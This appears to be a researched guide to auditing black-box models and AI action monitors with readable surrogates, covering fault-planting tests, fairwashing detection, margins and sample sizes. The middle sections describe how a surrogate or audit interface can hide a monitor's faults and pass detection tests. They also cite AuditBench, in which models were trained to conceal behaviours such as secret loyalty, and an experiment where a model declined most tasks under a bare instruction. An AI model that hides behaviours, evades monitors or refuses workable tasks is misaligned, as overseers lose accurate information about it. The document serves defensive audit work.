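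A purpose-written script did better than the language model. It found all 24 flaws, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. Liu and Yang point out that the comparison is uneven, because they wrote the script knowing the three kinds of flaw, gave it a list of established risk factors, and built it around the same measures as the check. Still, a script seems the better first tool when a reviewer knows which kinds of flaw to look for, while the language model makes more sense for suggesting tests she hasn't thought of.

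*Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) reports much cleaner results from an earlier experiment on simulated patients. With a tool for calculations, GPT-6 Astra raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted in them. It did as well with queries alone as with the network's weights. However, that experiment used a narrower definition of false alarms, covering only the places where a flaw might have been, and models trained on real patients have many more natural irregularities to report.

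A finding that survives the check is true of the black box but may not be true of the world. In the stroke study, the language model also listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for random pairs of inputs. If a model gives an input a surprising effect, the auditor needs outcome data to tell whether the effect is an error or a discovery.

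### Faults that a short card leaves out

The language model's surrogates, typically 128 terms long, had a mean R² only 0.017 higher than the analyst's 42-term surrogates. But the shorter surrogates could miss more than this small difference suggests. Apart from two interactions that the analyst had fixed in advance, they only added up separate effects, so they couldn't fully represent any of the eight planted groups. About a fifth of the terms in the longer surrogates were products of two inputs, which can fully represent such groups.

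A surrogate could have an R² of 0.95 and still omit the model's only flaw. The planted flaw affecting women with a visual field loss made the log-odds 1.0 too low for 8% of patients. If the model's log-odds have a variance of 2.25, missing this flaw completely would add at most 0.08 × 0.92, or about 0.07, to the surrogate's mean squared error and lower its R² by about 0.03.

The reviewer doesn't have to read 128 terms to avoid this. She can keep the short card for reading and search its errors for groups of cases that the monitor scores much higher or lower than the card does. But the average error in a group can badly understate the fault. Suppose the monitor's log-odds are 1 too low for actions that have an approval and also send data outside, and that all four combinations are equally common. The best additive card absorbs most of the distortion:

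| Approved | Sends data outside | Distortion in the monitor | Part the card absorbs | Error left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Yes | No | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| No | Yes | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Yes | Yes | −1 | −0.75 | −0.25 |

The faulty group's average error is only −0.25, no larger in size than the average errors of the three sound groups. But if she adds an item for "approved and sends data outside" and refits the card, the new item gets the full −1. Liu and Yang changed their measure before the first run because average errors had likewise understated the flaws they planted.

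The example also shows that a group's risk score can be too low only relative to a reference. In the simulated experiment, with no tool and a one-sentence instruction, GPT-6 Astra declined 17 of 21 tasks, partly because it is mathematically impossible to say what a group's risk should be without a reference. When Liu and Yang told it to choose a sensible reference, name it and continue, it declined none of 24 tasks. A reviewer should also choose a sensible reference and name it in her report, for instance by writing that the monitor scores these actions 1 lower than the separate effects of approval and outside data would imply.

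### Faults of a kind nobody announced

Liu and Yang's prompt didn't mention planted flaws, but it asked for exactly the three kinds of problem they had planted. The flaws were also large, mostly a full unit of log-odds, and all the models came from one well-known trial. Finding 96% of them is therefore little evidence of how well the method would find small faults or faults of unexpected kinds.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a search without such hints. They trained 56 versions of language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and to avoid admitting it. An auditing agent, itself a language model, then questioned each version and could make ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. The drop from 96% could have several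 causes, including the models' training in concealment and the agent's use of Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model than GPT-6 Astra.

How the agent searched also affected which faults it found. Using ordinary conversation, it identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but excessive deference to users in only 17. When it also had summaries of automated test conversations, it identified the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the deference in 41. An auditor who uses only one method will probably miss kinds of faults that another would catch.

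People also do badly at finding faults without a hint about what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people whether they would recommend an image classifier for use, and warned only some of them about possible irrelevant marks. None of the three explanation methods helped the unwarned group spot a faulty classifier. Some methods also pointed to a mark that a sound classifier didn't use. The earlier *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, 2020) found that people judged models mainly by their predictions and failed to identify defective ones from the explanations. Neither study tested scorecards.

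According to Tan and colleagues, a major advantage of readable surrogates is that the auditor needn't decide in advance what to look for. That seems right when the fault appears as a strange curve or a surprising number of points. But it doesn't help the auditor find a fault that involves a property missing from the inputs, or a combination the card can't express.

A reviewer can find out which flaws her auditor would miss by planting some in the monitor she has to approve, even without access to its code. A colleague writes a small program that passes each action to the monitor and changes some of the scores, for example by lowering the log-odds by 0.3, 0.6 or 1.0 when the agent works at night. The auditor gets several altered versions and some unaltered ones, without being told which is which or what kinds of flaw to expect. If the auditor finds the shifts of 0.6 and 1.0 but misses the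 one of 0.3, the reviewer shouldn't rely on a report of no faults to rule out effects as small as 0.3.

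## How a close approximation can mislead a reviewer

A short card can leave out a planted flaw with very little loss of fidelity. A surrogate can likewise leave out a black box's unequal treatment of a small group and lose very little fidelity, so a reviewer who reads only the surrogate may approve a black box she would otherwise have rejected.

### Unequal treatment that disappears

Suppose a lender's black box approves 60% of 9,000 applicants in one group and 40% of 1,000 applicants in another. A surrogate makes the same decisions, except that it approves 200 more people in the second group.

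| | Applicants | Black box approves | Surrogate approves | Matching decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 9,000 | 5,400 (60%) | 5,400 (60%) | 100% |
| Smaller group | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 600 (60%) | 80% |
| Both | 10,000 | 5,800 (58%) | 6,000 (60%) | 98% |

The surrogate has a fidelity of 98%, but the black box's gap of 20 percentage points has gone.

The disagreement rates within the two groups limit how far the gap can shift. Within one group, let u be the share of people whom only the surrogate approves, and v the share whom only the black box approves. The surrogate's approval rate differs from the black box's by u − v, while the two disagree on u + v of the people. Since u − v can't be larger in size than u + v, a group's approval rate can move by at most its disagreement rate. The gap is the difference between two approval rates, so

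change in the gap ≤ disagreement in group 1 + disagreement in group 2

In the example, the limit is 0 + 20 = 20 points. The surrogate reaches it because all its errors go in the same direction. If it had instead approved 100 people the black box refused and refused 100 people the black box approved, its fidelity would still be 98%, but the gap would be unchanged.

Overall fidelity gives a much weaker guarantee, because all the disagreements could fall in the smaller group. If that group makes up a share p of cases and the overall disagreement rate is D, the gap can shift by up to D / p, which here is 0.02 / 0.10, or 20 points. Keeping the shift below 5 points would require overall fidelity above 99.5% for a group this size, and above 99.95% for a group that makes up 1% of cases.

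*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a surrogate changes the gap between two groups' approval rates by exactly the difference between its average errors for the two groups, counting wrongful approvals as positive and wrongful rejections as negative. The paper also measures this change for additive models and small decision trees that imitated neural networks and logistic regressions on four data sets. None of these surrogates was built to hide anything, and in 14 of the 16 combinations the gap changed by less than 2 points. The other two surrogates imitated a neural network that predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam. They changed the gaps between racial groups by an average of 3.9 and 4.9 points, and their fidelity for the worst-matched group was more than 11 points below their overall fidelity.

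A difference in fidelity between groups is therefore a reason to look further, but a reviewer can't infer from it how far the gap has moved. On income data, one tree's fidelity differed by 3.4 points between men and women, but the gap changed by only 0.5. Fidelity isn't always lowest for the smallest group. Balancing the groups in the fitting data didn't reliably reduce the difference in fidelity, and in one case considerably increased it.

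If the reviewer has the black box's decisions and knows which group each person belongs to, the best check is to calculate each group's approval rate directly from those decisions, without a surrogate. For a monitor, she might compare how often it flags harmless messages written in fluent and in poor English. She should then calculate the same rates from the surrogate and report both, so that readers can see how much of the gap the surrogate reproduces.

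### Detecting a surrogate that hides a gap

A company that chooses which surrogate to submit could exploit this weakness to hide unequal treatment, a practice called *fairwashing*. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, propose a test for it called FRAUD-Detect. In their setting, people who suspect unequal treatment give an auditor their data and the decisions they received. The company gives the auditor a surrogate she can query, but no access to the black box.

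The test covers yes/no decisions and two groups, and it considers only differences in approval rates. For each group, the auditor calculates two numbers:

- T, the share of people approved by the black box whom the surrogate also approves;
- F, the share of people refused by the black box whom the surrogate approves.

In the lending example, T is 100% in both groups, but F is 0% in the larger group and 33% (200/600) in the smaller one. FRAUD-Detect combines such differences into a single number, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. FRAUD-Detect flags the surrogate if the divergence exceeds a threshold. The divergence can become infinite when one of the rates is zero, so an auditor should also look at the rates themselves.

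T and F also show why an honest surrogate can understate a gap. If the black box approves a share a of a group, the surrogate approves aT + (1 − a)F. When T and F are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

surrogate's gap = (T − F) × black box's gap

With T at 90% and F at 10%, the lender's 20-point gap shrinks to 16 points. Shamsabadi and colleagues call this shrinkage irreducible and conclude that nobody can fully eliminate fairwashing while the black box treats groups unequally. That seems too strong, because a surrogate's errors can cancel out within each group. If T is 90% in both groups, and F is 15% in the larger group and about 7% in the smaller one, the surrogate shows the full 20 points. FRAUD-Detect would register a difference between the groups in this case, even though the surrogate's gap is correct, but none in the case where the gap shrinks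 to 16.

Shamsabadi and colleagues tried the test on logistic regressions and decision trees that imitated four kinds of black box. The divergence generally rose as the surrogates hid more of the gap, but its usual level depended heavily on the data. The figures below are for decision trees that imitated AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak classifiers.

| Data | Average divergence, 5% fairwashing | Average divergence, 50% fairwashing |
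|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.105 | 0.206 |
| Income | 0.128 | 0.148 |
| Bank marketing | 0.035 | 0.034 |

On the bank data, the divergence couldn't separate mild from severe fairwashing. An auditor therefore can't reuse a threshold from one case in another.

A company might also know about the test and choose a surrogate that passes it. On the COMPAS data, one black box had a gap of 21.4 points. A logistic surrogate could pass a threshold of 0.2 while showing no gap. To pass a threshold of 0.1, it had to show a gap of at least 10.7 points, so it could still hide half of the black box's gap. But logistic surrogates with only 5% fairwashing had an average divergence of 0.101 on the same data, so the stricter threshold would probably flag about half of those too.

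The auditor in this setting already has the black box's decisions for the people who complained, so she can calculate the real gap among them without FRAUD-Detect. The test is meant to help her judge whether someone shaped the surrogate to hide that gap. Shamsabadi and colleagues point out that a difference between the black box's gap and the surrogate's isn't enough to show this, because innocent design choices can also cause it. FRAUD-Detect gives some further evidence of manipulation, but on these results that evidence is too weak to support an accusation alone.

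The auditor can get more evidence by fitting surrogates of her own. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes an earlier proposal to collect many surrogates with similar fidelity and measure the range of gaps they show. If twenty independently fitted cards show gaps of 14 to 20 points and the company's card shows 1 point, the company should have to explain how it chose that card. None of these methods is conclusive, and *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) lists audits that withstand advanced manipulation as an open challenge.

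### Equally good rules that tell different stories

A close approximation can also mislead a reviewer when nobody has manipulated anything, because two rules with the same fidelity may describe the black box quite differently. Suppose that in a log of 1,000 actions, most of those taken at night happen while no user is logged in.

| | Actions | Flagged by the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Night, no user logged in | 190 | 190 |
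| Night, user logged in | 10 | 5 |
| Day, no user logged in | 10 | 5 |
| Day, user logged in | 790 | 0 |

The rules "flag everything at night" and "flag everything with no user logged in" each disagree with the monitor on 10 actions, so both have a fidelity of 99%. After reading the first, the reviewer might worry that the monitor penalizes people who work late or live in another time zone. After reading the second, she would probably think the monitor works as intended.

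The reviewer can expose the problem by refitting on resampled data. She draws 1,000 actions at random from the fitting set, with replacement, and repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of items and any rounding. If she does this 100 times, allowing only one item each time, the procedure will select the night rule about 45 times and the login rule about 45 times, and the two will tie in the rest. Fidelity stays near 99% throughout, so it doesn't show that the rule keeps changing.

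Counting how many of the 100 cards include each item can also mislead. Every card has one or the other of the two items, but each appears on only about half of the cards, so both may look unimportant. She should therefore also count how often at least one of a correlated pair appears. For trees, she can count how often the same structure recurs. *Approximation Trees* (2018) applies this check separately at several depths to 100 trees that imitate a single random forest. Depth matters because the first questions in a tree may be stable while the later ones, which rest on fewer cases, change from sample to sample.

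Only 20 of the 1,000 actions distinguish the two rules, so resampling can show that the choice between them is arbitrary but not which one is right. If the reviewer can query the monitor, she can take a daytime action with a user logged in and test it with only the time changed, then with only the login status changed. Otherwise she should look for more actions of these two rare kinds. If she can't find any, she should report both rules and say that the data don't distinguish them.

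A rule can also be stable but wrong. If the log records the time but not the login status, the night item will appear on all 100 cards as a substitute for login status, even if the monitor ignores the time. Age may similarly substitute for the missing answers in a surrogate for COMPAS.

### New cases and new versions

Fidelity is an average over the test cases, so it can change when the mix of cases changes. Suppose a card matches the monitor on 99% of routine actions and 79% of maintenance actions. If maintenance makes up 5% of the work, overall fidelity is 98%. If the company moves to a new system and maintenance rises to 30% of the work, fidelity falls to 93% without any change to the card or the monitor, but a test on the old cases would still give 98%.

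The reviewer can catch this by comparing the card with the monitor on a fresh random sample every month. If fidelity is still 98%, a sample of 300 actions should produce about six disagreements, and 11 or more would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. Before refitting anything, she should check what kind of work the disagreements come from. If nearly all are maintenance actions, a separate card for maintenance may help more than new points on the existing one. She should also track agreement on flagged actions separately, because overall agreement can look good when alarms are rare.

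An update to the monitor needs a different check. The reviewer can keep a fixed set of actions with the old version's scores, and send the same actions to the new version. If the scores are the same, her earlier results probably still apply. If they have changed, she needs to compare the card with the new scores, because the card may still fit, need only a new threshold, or need a complete refit with new test cases.

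A random reference set can miss a change that affects few actions. If one action in 200 reads a password, a random set of 300 has a 22% chance of containing no password reads, in which case an update that affects only password reads would leave every score in the set unchanged. A safer set includes around thirty examples of each item on the card, some actions that score close to the alarm threshold, and the altered actions from earlier fault tests. A company may also update its monitor without telling anyone, so the reviewer should resend part of the set regularly.

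This assumes that the monitor the auditor queries is the one the company uses. According to Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, she can't establish this through an interface that the company provides for audits, however many queries she sends. She needs a second source that the company doesn't control, such as the results that ordinary users see. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention that researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections. The official data would have looked normal without the public interface to compare it with.

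For the office monitor, the second source could be the records of the team that receives the alarms. Suppose the reviewer takes 200 actions from those records and sends them to the monitor again. If the monitor is slightly random and repeats its decisions 98% of the time, she should expect about four mismatches. Eight or more would happen by chance just under 5% of the time, so eight would be a good reason to ask whether the monitor she is testing is the one that produced the records. There may be an innocent explanation, such as an update made after the records were collected.

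The reviewer shouldn't take the 98% figure from the company. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that a company that supplies the expected rate of mismatches can set that rate high enough to hide any differences it wants to. She could instead estimate the rate from the team's records by comparing the monitor's repeated judgments of identical actions.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested their method on US income data, in a simulation that involved no real company. The audit interface hid a large gap between men and women. The second source didn't record gender, so they guessed it from first names, with 94.2% accuracy. They report a 70% chance of detecting the manipulation with 127 comparisons. The formula in their paper gives close to 100% for the same settings, so the 70% should be treated as a rough figure.

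### Whether people can check a readable rule

The argument for readable surrogates depends on people noticing errors in them. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple pricing model. Some saw its formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, but both versions gave the same rounded prediction for nearly all the apartments.

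People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The experiments also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced this apartment far too high.

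| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original prices | People corrected it less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices closer to the US average | People corrected it less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimate before meeting the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about the unusual rooms | People corrected it less without the warning; no significant difference with it |

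Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people overlooked the odd number of bathrooms because the formula gave them too much to look at. The fourth experiment supports this, since a short warning removed most of the harm. In the first two experiments, people who could see the longer formula, with all eight inputs and their weights, were also the worst at guessing the model's predictions for ordinary apartments and made the largest errors in their own.

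These participants were members of the public who wanted to estimate a price, while an auditor reads a rule to find faults in it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues were doing something closer to an audit when they read the formula, noticed that it would overvalue bathrooms, and designed the unusual apartments to exploit this. They say this would have been harder with a black box. A readable rule therefore seems more useful to someone who searches it for faults than to someone who has it on the screen while doing another task.

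A more recent study is also discouraging, although it didn't directly test whether people spot errors. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals. About half saw the curves of an additive model with six inputs, and the others got no information about how the model worked. The average error was 109 bikes with the curves and 116 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that detecting such a small effect reliably would have taken roughly 1,300 to 2,000 people, so the study can't rule out a slight benefit. Participants also saw the curves only once, before predicting, and nobody checked whether they had studied them.

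A shorter rule isn't necessarily easier to judge, either. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) tested explanations that list a model's most important inputs and found no evidence that the number listed affected people's ability to tell which of two models was more accurate. This is consistent with the apartment results, since predicting what a model will do is a different task from judging its quality.

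For text, people may also apply a written item differently from the language model that fills in the card. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026), 15 people scored a language model's responses against written objectives, using a scoring guide and examples. Over 400 judgments, their scores correlated at only 0.50 with those of an automated judge. The people may have found the items' names clear and still applied the items differently from the judge. This problem is separate from J-Miner's misleading variable names, which came from inside the classifier.

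A company that relies on people to review its cards should test how well they do it. It could ask several reviewers to predict which of 40 logged actions set off the monitor's alarm, with the card for half of the actions and without it for the rest. It could also give them a copy of the card with one deliberate mistake, such as adding 2 points for a user's approval instead of subtracting them, and see who notices.

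The apartment experiments suggest two easy changes to the review. Reviewers can write down their own judgment of an action before they see the card's total, as people did in the third experiment. The card can also show a warning whenever an action has a combination of items that occurred fewer than, say, five times in the fitting data. There is little evidence that either change helps with scorecards, so the company should repeat the test with the deliberate mistake after making them.

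## Deciding whether the loss is acceptable

The rule for screening messages caught 70 of 100 harmful messages, while the monitor caught 90 at the same false-alarm rate. That loss is probably too large if the company wants to replace the monitor with the rule. It matters much less if the company only wants to tell its staff roughly what sets off an alarm. The reviewer therefore has to know what the rule is for before she can judge it. She also has to decide before the test how much loss is acceptable, because it is easy to find a reason to call a loss small after seeing it.

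She can work in this order:

1. Write down the claim that the surrogate has to support.
2. Describe what would happen, and to whom, if the claim were wrong.
3. Set margins for missed cases, extra alarms and gaps between groups.
4. Calculate how many cases the test needs.
5. Freeze the surrogate and test it once.
6. Accept the claim, accept a narrower one, or reject it.

### From a claim to a margin

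The claim that "the rule is a good approximation of the monitor" is untestable because it doesn't specify what the rule has to be good enough for. A better claim is that "the rule can replace the monitor without missing many more harmful messages", which auditors can test once they put a number on "many".

The acceptable margin should depend on how much harm the missed messages would do. Suppose a company handles 100 harmful messages a week. Each percentage point of lost detection lets through one more of them a week, so a margin of 5 points lets through 260 more a year. If most of these are clumsy phishing attempts that other defences stop, the company may accept that. If one in fifty leads to the theft of customer data, the same margin allows about five more thefts a year, and the company should probably choose a smaller one.

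Simpler alternatives also limit how much loss is acceptable. If a keyword filter catches 80 of the 100 harmful messages with the same number of false alarms, a rule that loses 10 points does no better than the filter. Every replacement should also be compared with the original monitor. A company that replaces its monitor four times, and allows each replacement to lose 5 points against the previous one, can end up 20 points worse without failing a test.

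The margin for extra alarms depends mostly on how many alarms people can review. A team that can check 400 alarms a week and already gets 288 from the monitor has room for 112 more. A margin of 100 extra false alarms per 10,000 messages would leave it a little slack.

The margin for group gaps limits how far the surrogate's gap may differ from the black box's. If a lender's black box has a gap of 20 percentage points between two groups' approval rates, a margin of 3 points requires the surrogate's gap to be between 17 and 23 points. The auditor doesn't need to test the gap separately if she is certain that the surrogate's rates of disagreement with the black box in the two groups add up to less than 3 points, because the two gaps can't differ by more than that sum.

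### Margins for the four purposes

The margins in this table are only examples, but they show how much the purpose changes what the reviewer has to limit.

| Purpose | What she limits | Example of a margin |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the black box | Disagreement in either direction | The rule repeats at least 80% of the monitor's flags, and the monitor repeats at least 80% of the rule's |
| Find faults | The size of fault that the audit could miss | The auditor finds at least 90% of planted shifts of 0.6 in log-odds |
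| Justify single decisions | Wrong reasons | At most 1 stated reason in 100 fails a test on the black box |
| Replace the black box | Missed cases and extra alarms | At most 5 points of lost detection and 100 extra false alarms per 10,000 messages |

A rule meant to describe the monitor needs limits on how much better it can perform, as well as how much worse. A rule that caught 98 harmful messages when the monitor caught 90 would be an excellent replacement, but it would mislead anyone who used it to learn what the monitor misses.

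When the approximation is used to find faults, the reviewer should base the margin on how well the auditor finds planted flaws. To show with 95% confidence that the auditor finds at least 90% of flaws of a given size, the reviewer needs the auditor to find 29 out of 29 planted flaws of that size, or 45 out of 46. The reviewer also needs to limit false leads, based on how many suspected flaws she can check.

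Keeping the loss within an acceptable margin doesn't help a person who gets a wrong reason for a decision. If the company can query the black box, it should test each stated reason by changing the relevant fact and checking whether the decision changes. The company can then use the margin to check the whole process rather than to excuse individual errors.

### Testing against the margin

A *non-inferiority test* checks whether a new method performs no worse than an old one, within a margin fixed in advance. Medical researchers use it when a new diagnostic test has another advantage, such as being cheaper or letting patients take their own samples. They give both diagnostic tests to the same patients and calculate a confidence interval for the loss in detection. The new diagnostic test passes only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. Similarly, a readable rule has the advantage that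 people can read it, so it doesn't have to outperform the monitor.

The screening rule lost 20 points, with a 95% interval of 11 to 29. Against a margin of 5 points it fails clearly, since even the most favourable end of the interval is more than twice the margin. Two other results, both invented, show how this test differs from an ordinary test for a difference:

| Loss in points (95% interval) | Ordinary test | Result with a 5-point margin |
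|---|---|---|
| 20 (11 to 29) | Significant difference | Fails, and the loss is larger than the margin |
| 3 (−2 to 8) | No significant difference | Fails, because the loss could be as large as 8 |
| 3 (2 to 4) | Significant difference | Passes |

If the sample is small enough, an ordinary significance test can fail to detect a difference for almost any rule. But a small sample makes a non-inferiority test harder for the company to pass, because it widens the confidence interval.

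Careless labelling or a poor choice of test messages can let a bad rule pass. Suppose a fifth of the messages labelled harmful are really harmless, and the monitor and the rule flag equally few of those. A true loss of 20 points would then appear as 16. The measured loss would also shrink if the test set contained many harmful messages that neither model can detect. The reviewer should have a second person label a sample of the messages and should set a minimum for the monitor's own detection rate. If the monitor normally catches 90% of harmful messages but only 50% in the test, something is wrong with the test cases, and a small loss on them is weak evidence that the rule is acceptable.

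For a replacement, only the end of the interval with the larger loss has to lie inside the margin. For a description or a group gap, both ends have to lie inside it, and statisticians call this check an *equivalence test*.

A rule that has to pass several tests also needs more cases. If a good rule has an 80% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it has only a 51% chance of passing all three.

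### How many harmful cases the test needs

The number depends on how often the two models differ. Let D be the share of harmful cases that only one of them catches, L the true loss and M the margin. For a two-sided 95% interval and an 80% chance of passing, the number of harmful cases is approximately

n = 7.85 × (D − L²) / (M − L)²

where 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, before rounding. The 1.96 comes from the confidence level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call *power*. If only one model catches 10% of harmful cases, the true loss is 2 points and the margin is 5, then

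n = 7.85 × (0.10 − 0.0004) / 0.0009 ≈ 869

Small changes in the assumptions have large effects:

| Caught by only one model | True loss | Margin | Harmful cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 points | 5 points | 314 |
| 10% | 2 points | 5 points | 869 |
| 10% | 4 points | 5 points | about 7,700 |
| 10% | 2 points | 10 points | 123 |
| 24% | 2 points | 5 points | about 2,100 |

In the screening example, 24 of the 100 harmful messages were caught by only one model, so the last row is the most realistic for that rule. A company whose rule really loses 4 points would do better to improve the rule than to collect thousands of harmful cases.

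If one message in a hundred is harmful, finding 869 harmful cases means labelling about 87,000 messages. The reviewer can avoid labelling most of them if she sets the margin as a ratio, for example by requiring the rule to catch at least 95% as many harmful messages as the monitor does. She then needs labels only for messages that at least one model flagged, about 3,200 at the rates in the example. The formula above is for a difference in detection rates, so she would need to recalculate the sample size for the ratio.

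Using old incidents to enlarge the sample will make the rule's loss look too large if the company discovered those incidents through the monitor's own alarms, because the monitor caught all of them by definition. Attacks that staff write for the test are useful, but they aren't a random sample of real attacks, so the reviewer should report the loss on them separately.

Even if the rule catches every harmful message that the monitor catches, she needs at least 72 harmful cases before the interval excludes a loss of 5 points. The reasoning is the same as for the minimum of 59 harmless cases for a 5% false-alarm limit, but the number is higher here because the interval is two-sided.

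### Pricing misses and false alarms

A company that sets separate margins for misses and false alarms still needs a way to decide whether to accept more of one to reduce the other. Suppose lowering the rule's threshold raises its false-alarm rate from 2% to 5%. The rule then catches 85 harmful messages instead of 70, but produces 495 false alarms instead of 198. That is 297 / 15, or about 20, more false alarms for each additional harmful message caught. The lower threshold is therefore worth using if missing one harmful message is worse for the company than reviewing about 20 false alarms.

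*Net benefit* turns this comparison into a single number. If one miss costs as much as w reviews, then

net benefit = harmful messages caught − false alarms / w

Medical papers usually divide this by the number of patients, and they express w through the lowest risk at which a case is worth checking. Here a w of 20 means checking any message with at least a 1 in 21 chance of being harmful. For the 10,000 messages, the results are:

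| Cost of one miss | Monitor | Rule at 2% | Rule at 5% | Review every message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 70.2 | 50.2 | 35.5 | −890 |
| 50 reviews | 86.0 | 66.0 | 75.1 | −98 |
| 1,000 reviews | 89.8 | 69.8 | 84.5 | 90.1 |

The lower threshold recovers nearly half of the 20-point disadvantage if a miss is as bad as 50 reviews, but it makes things worse if a miss is only as bad as 10. If a miss is worse than about 970 reviews, the company should have people read every message, and neither the monitor nor the rule is good enough for choosing which ones they see.

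The figure of 20 reviews is uncertain. With only 100 harmful messages, the 15 extra catches could plausibly have been anywhere from 8 to 22, which puts the break-even point between about 14 and 37 reviews. The figure also depends on how common harmful messages are. If one message in 1,000 were harmful, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, each extra catch would come with about 200 false alarms.

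A builder who chooses w after seeing the results can usually make a preferred threshold look best. The company should agree on a range for w beforehand, and the report should give the net benefit across that range.

A good net benefit doesn't make up for failing a margin. At the lower threshold, the rule raises 580 alarms, but the team can check only 400. The rule could also miss every message of one rare, serious kind and still have a good net benefit. Net benefit is also hard to apply when the surrogate serves only as a description, because the harm from an error is then a mistaken belief about the monitor, which is difficult to express as a number of reviews.

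### What the law and supervisors require

As of early December 2026, none of the EU's AI Act, US bank guidance, or the framework from NIST, the US standards agency, sets a minimum fidelity for surrogates. A reviewer who reads in a submission that a card "meets the required 90%" should ask who set that requirement.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and enough transparency for their users to interpret the output, but it gives no percentages for either. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), these rules will take effect on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The list includes law enforcement and credit scoring, so it would cover the lender's black box. It would cover the office monitor only if the monitor's use matched one of the listed areas.

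According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these dates are fixed whether or not the technical standards are ready, and the high-risk rules generally apply to a system already in use only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. A lender could therefore keep using an old black-box model for years without having to comply with the rules.

Harmonised standards could still set numerical thresholds. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first harmonised standard, EN 18286, came out in October 2026. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), it gives a presumption only for Article 17, which concerns a provider's quality management. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) listed the standards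 on transparency, human oversight and bias as still in development. Any of these could include a threshold that affects surrogates. An international specification on explainability, ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025, is already available, but it isn't a harmonised standard, so following it brings no such presumption.

In the US, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, so a bank's submission that still relies on SR 11-7 is out of date. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It mentions interpretability measures and comparison with other models as ways to check a model's design, and a surrogate could contribute to either. Each bank sets its own performance thresholds. The guidance isn't enforceable, although supervisors can act against unsafe practices or violations of the law.

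A fitted scorecard may need validation under this guidance. The Federal Reserve exempts rule-based processes only if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies their design, and fitting a scorecard's points to a black box's scores clearly uses statistics. It would be safer for a bank to document and test a five-item card as a model than to argue that the card is too simple to count as one.

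The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, issued a separate framework for its examiners to cover these systems. The framework uses the government's new term "super intelligence" for what agencies used to call AI. It suggests stronger controls where a failure would do more damage, even if the technology is simple. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

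The OCC's AI supervisory framework treats explainability as one factor in a system's risk. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes the test as whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale that satisfies its legal duties, such as telling applicants why it refused them. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the OCC does not require a scoring formula or assign fixed controls to its four risk tiers.

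NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. A 2021 NIST report on explainable AI includes the principle that an explanation should correctly reflect how a system reaches its output, but it sets no minimum accuracy either.

The numbers that do appear in submissions mostly come from researchers. Confidence of 95% and power of 80% are conventions. The 85% cut-off for deciding that an image classifier relies on an irrelevant mark was chosen for one study, as were the thresholds Liu and Yang fixed before their stroke-model audit. Fixing such numbers in advance makes a study more trustworthy but doesn't make the numbers suitable for a different audit.

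In *Transparency Promotion with Model-Agnostic Linear Competitors*, Rafique, Wang and colleagues (2020) asked 71 people how much accuracy they would give up for a readable model that predicts whether customers will stay. Of the 61 who passed a comprehension check, the largest group would accept a loss of at most 5%. A few would accept no loss, and a few would accept a loss of any size. The question was about marketing, and most people would presumably answer differently if a missed case meant a stolen database.

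### Reaching a verdict

The reviewer accepts the claim if every interval lies inside its margin. If any interval doesn't, she can consider a narrower claim, but she should have written it down before the test. Otherwise the company can search the results for a kind of message on which the rule happened to do well.

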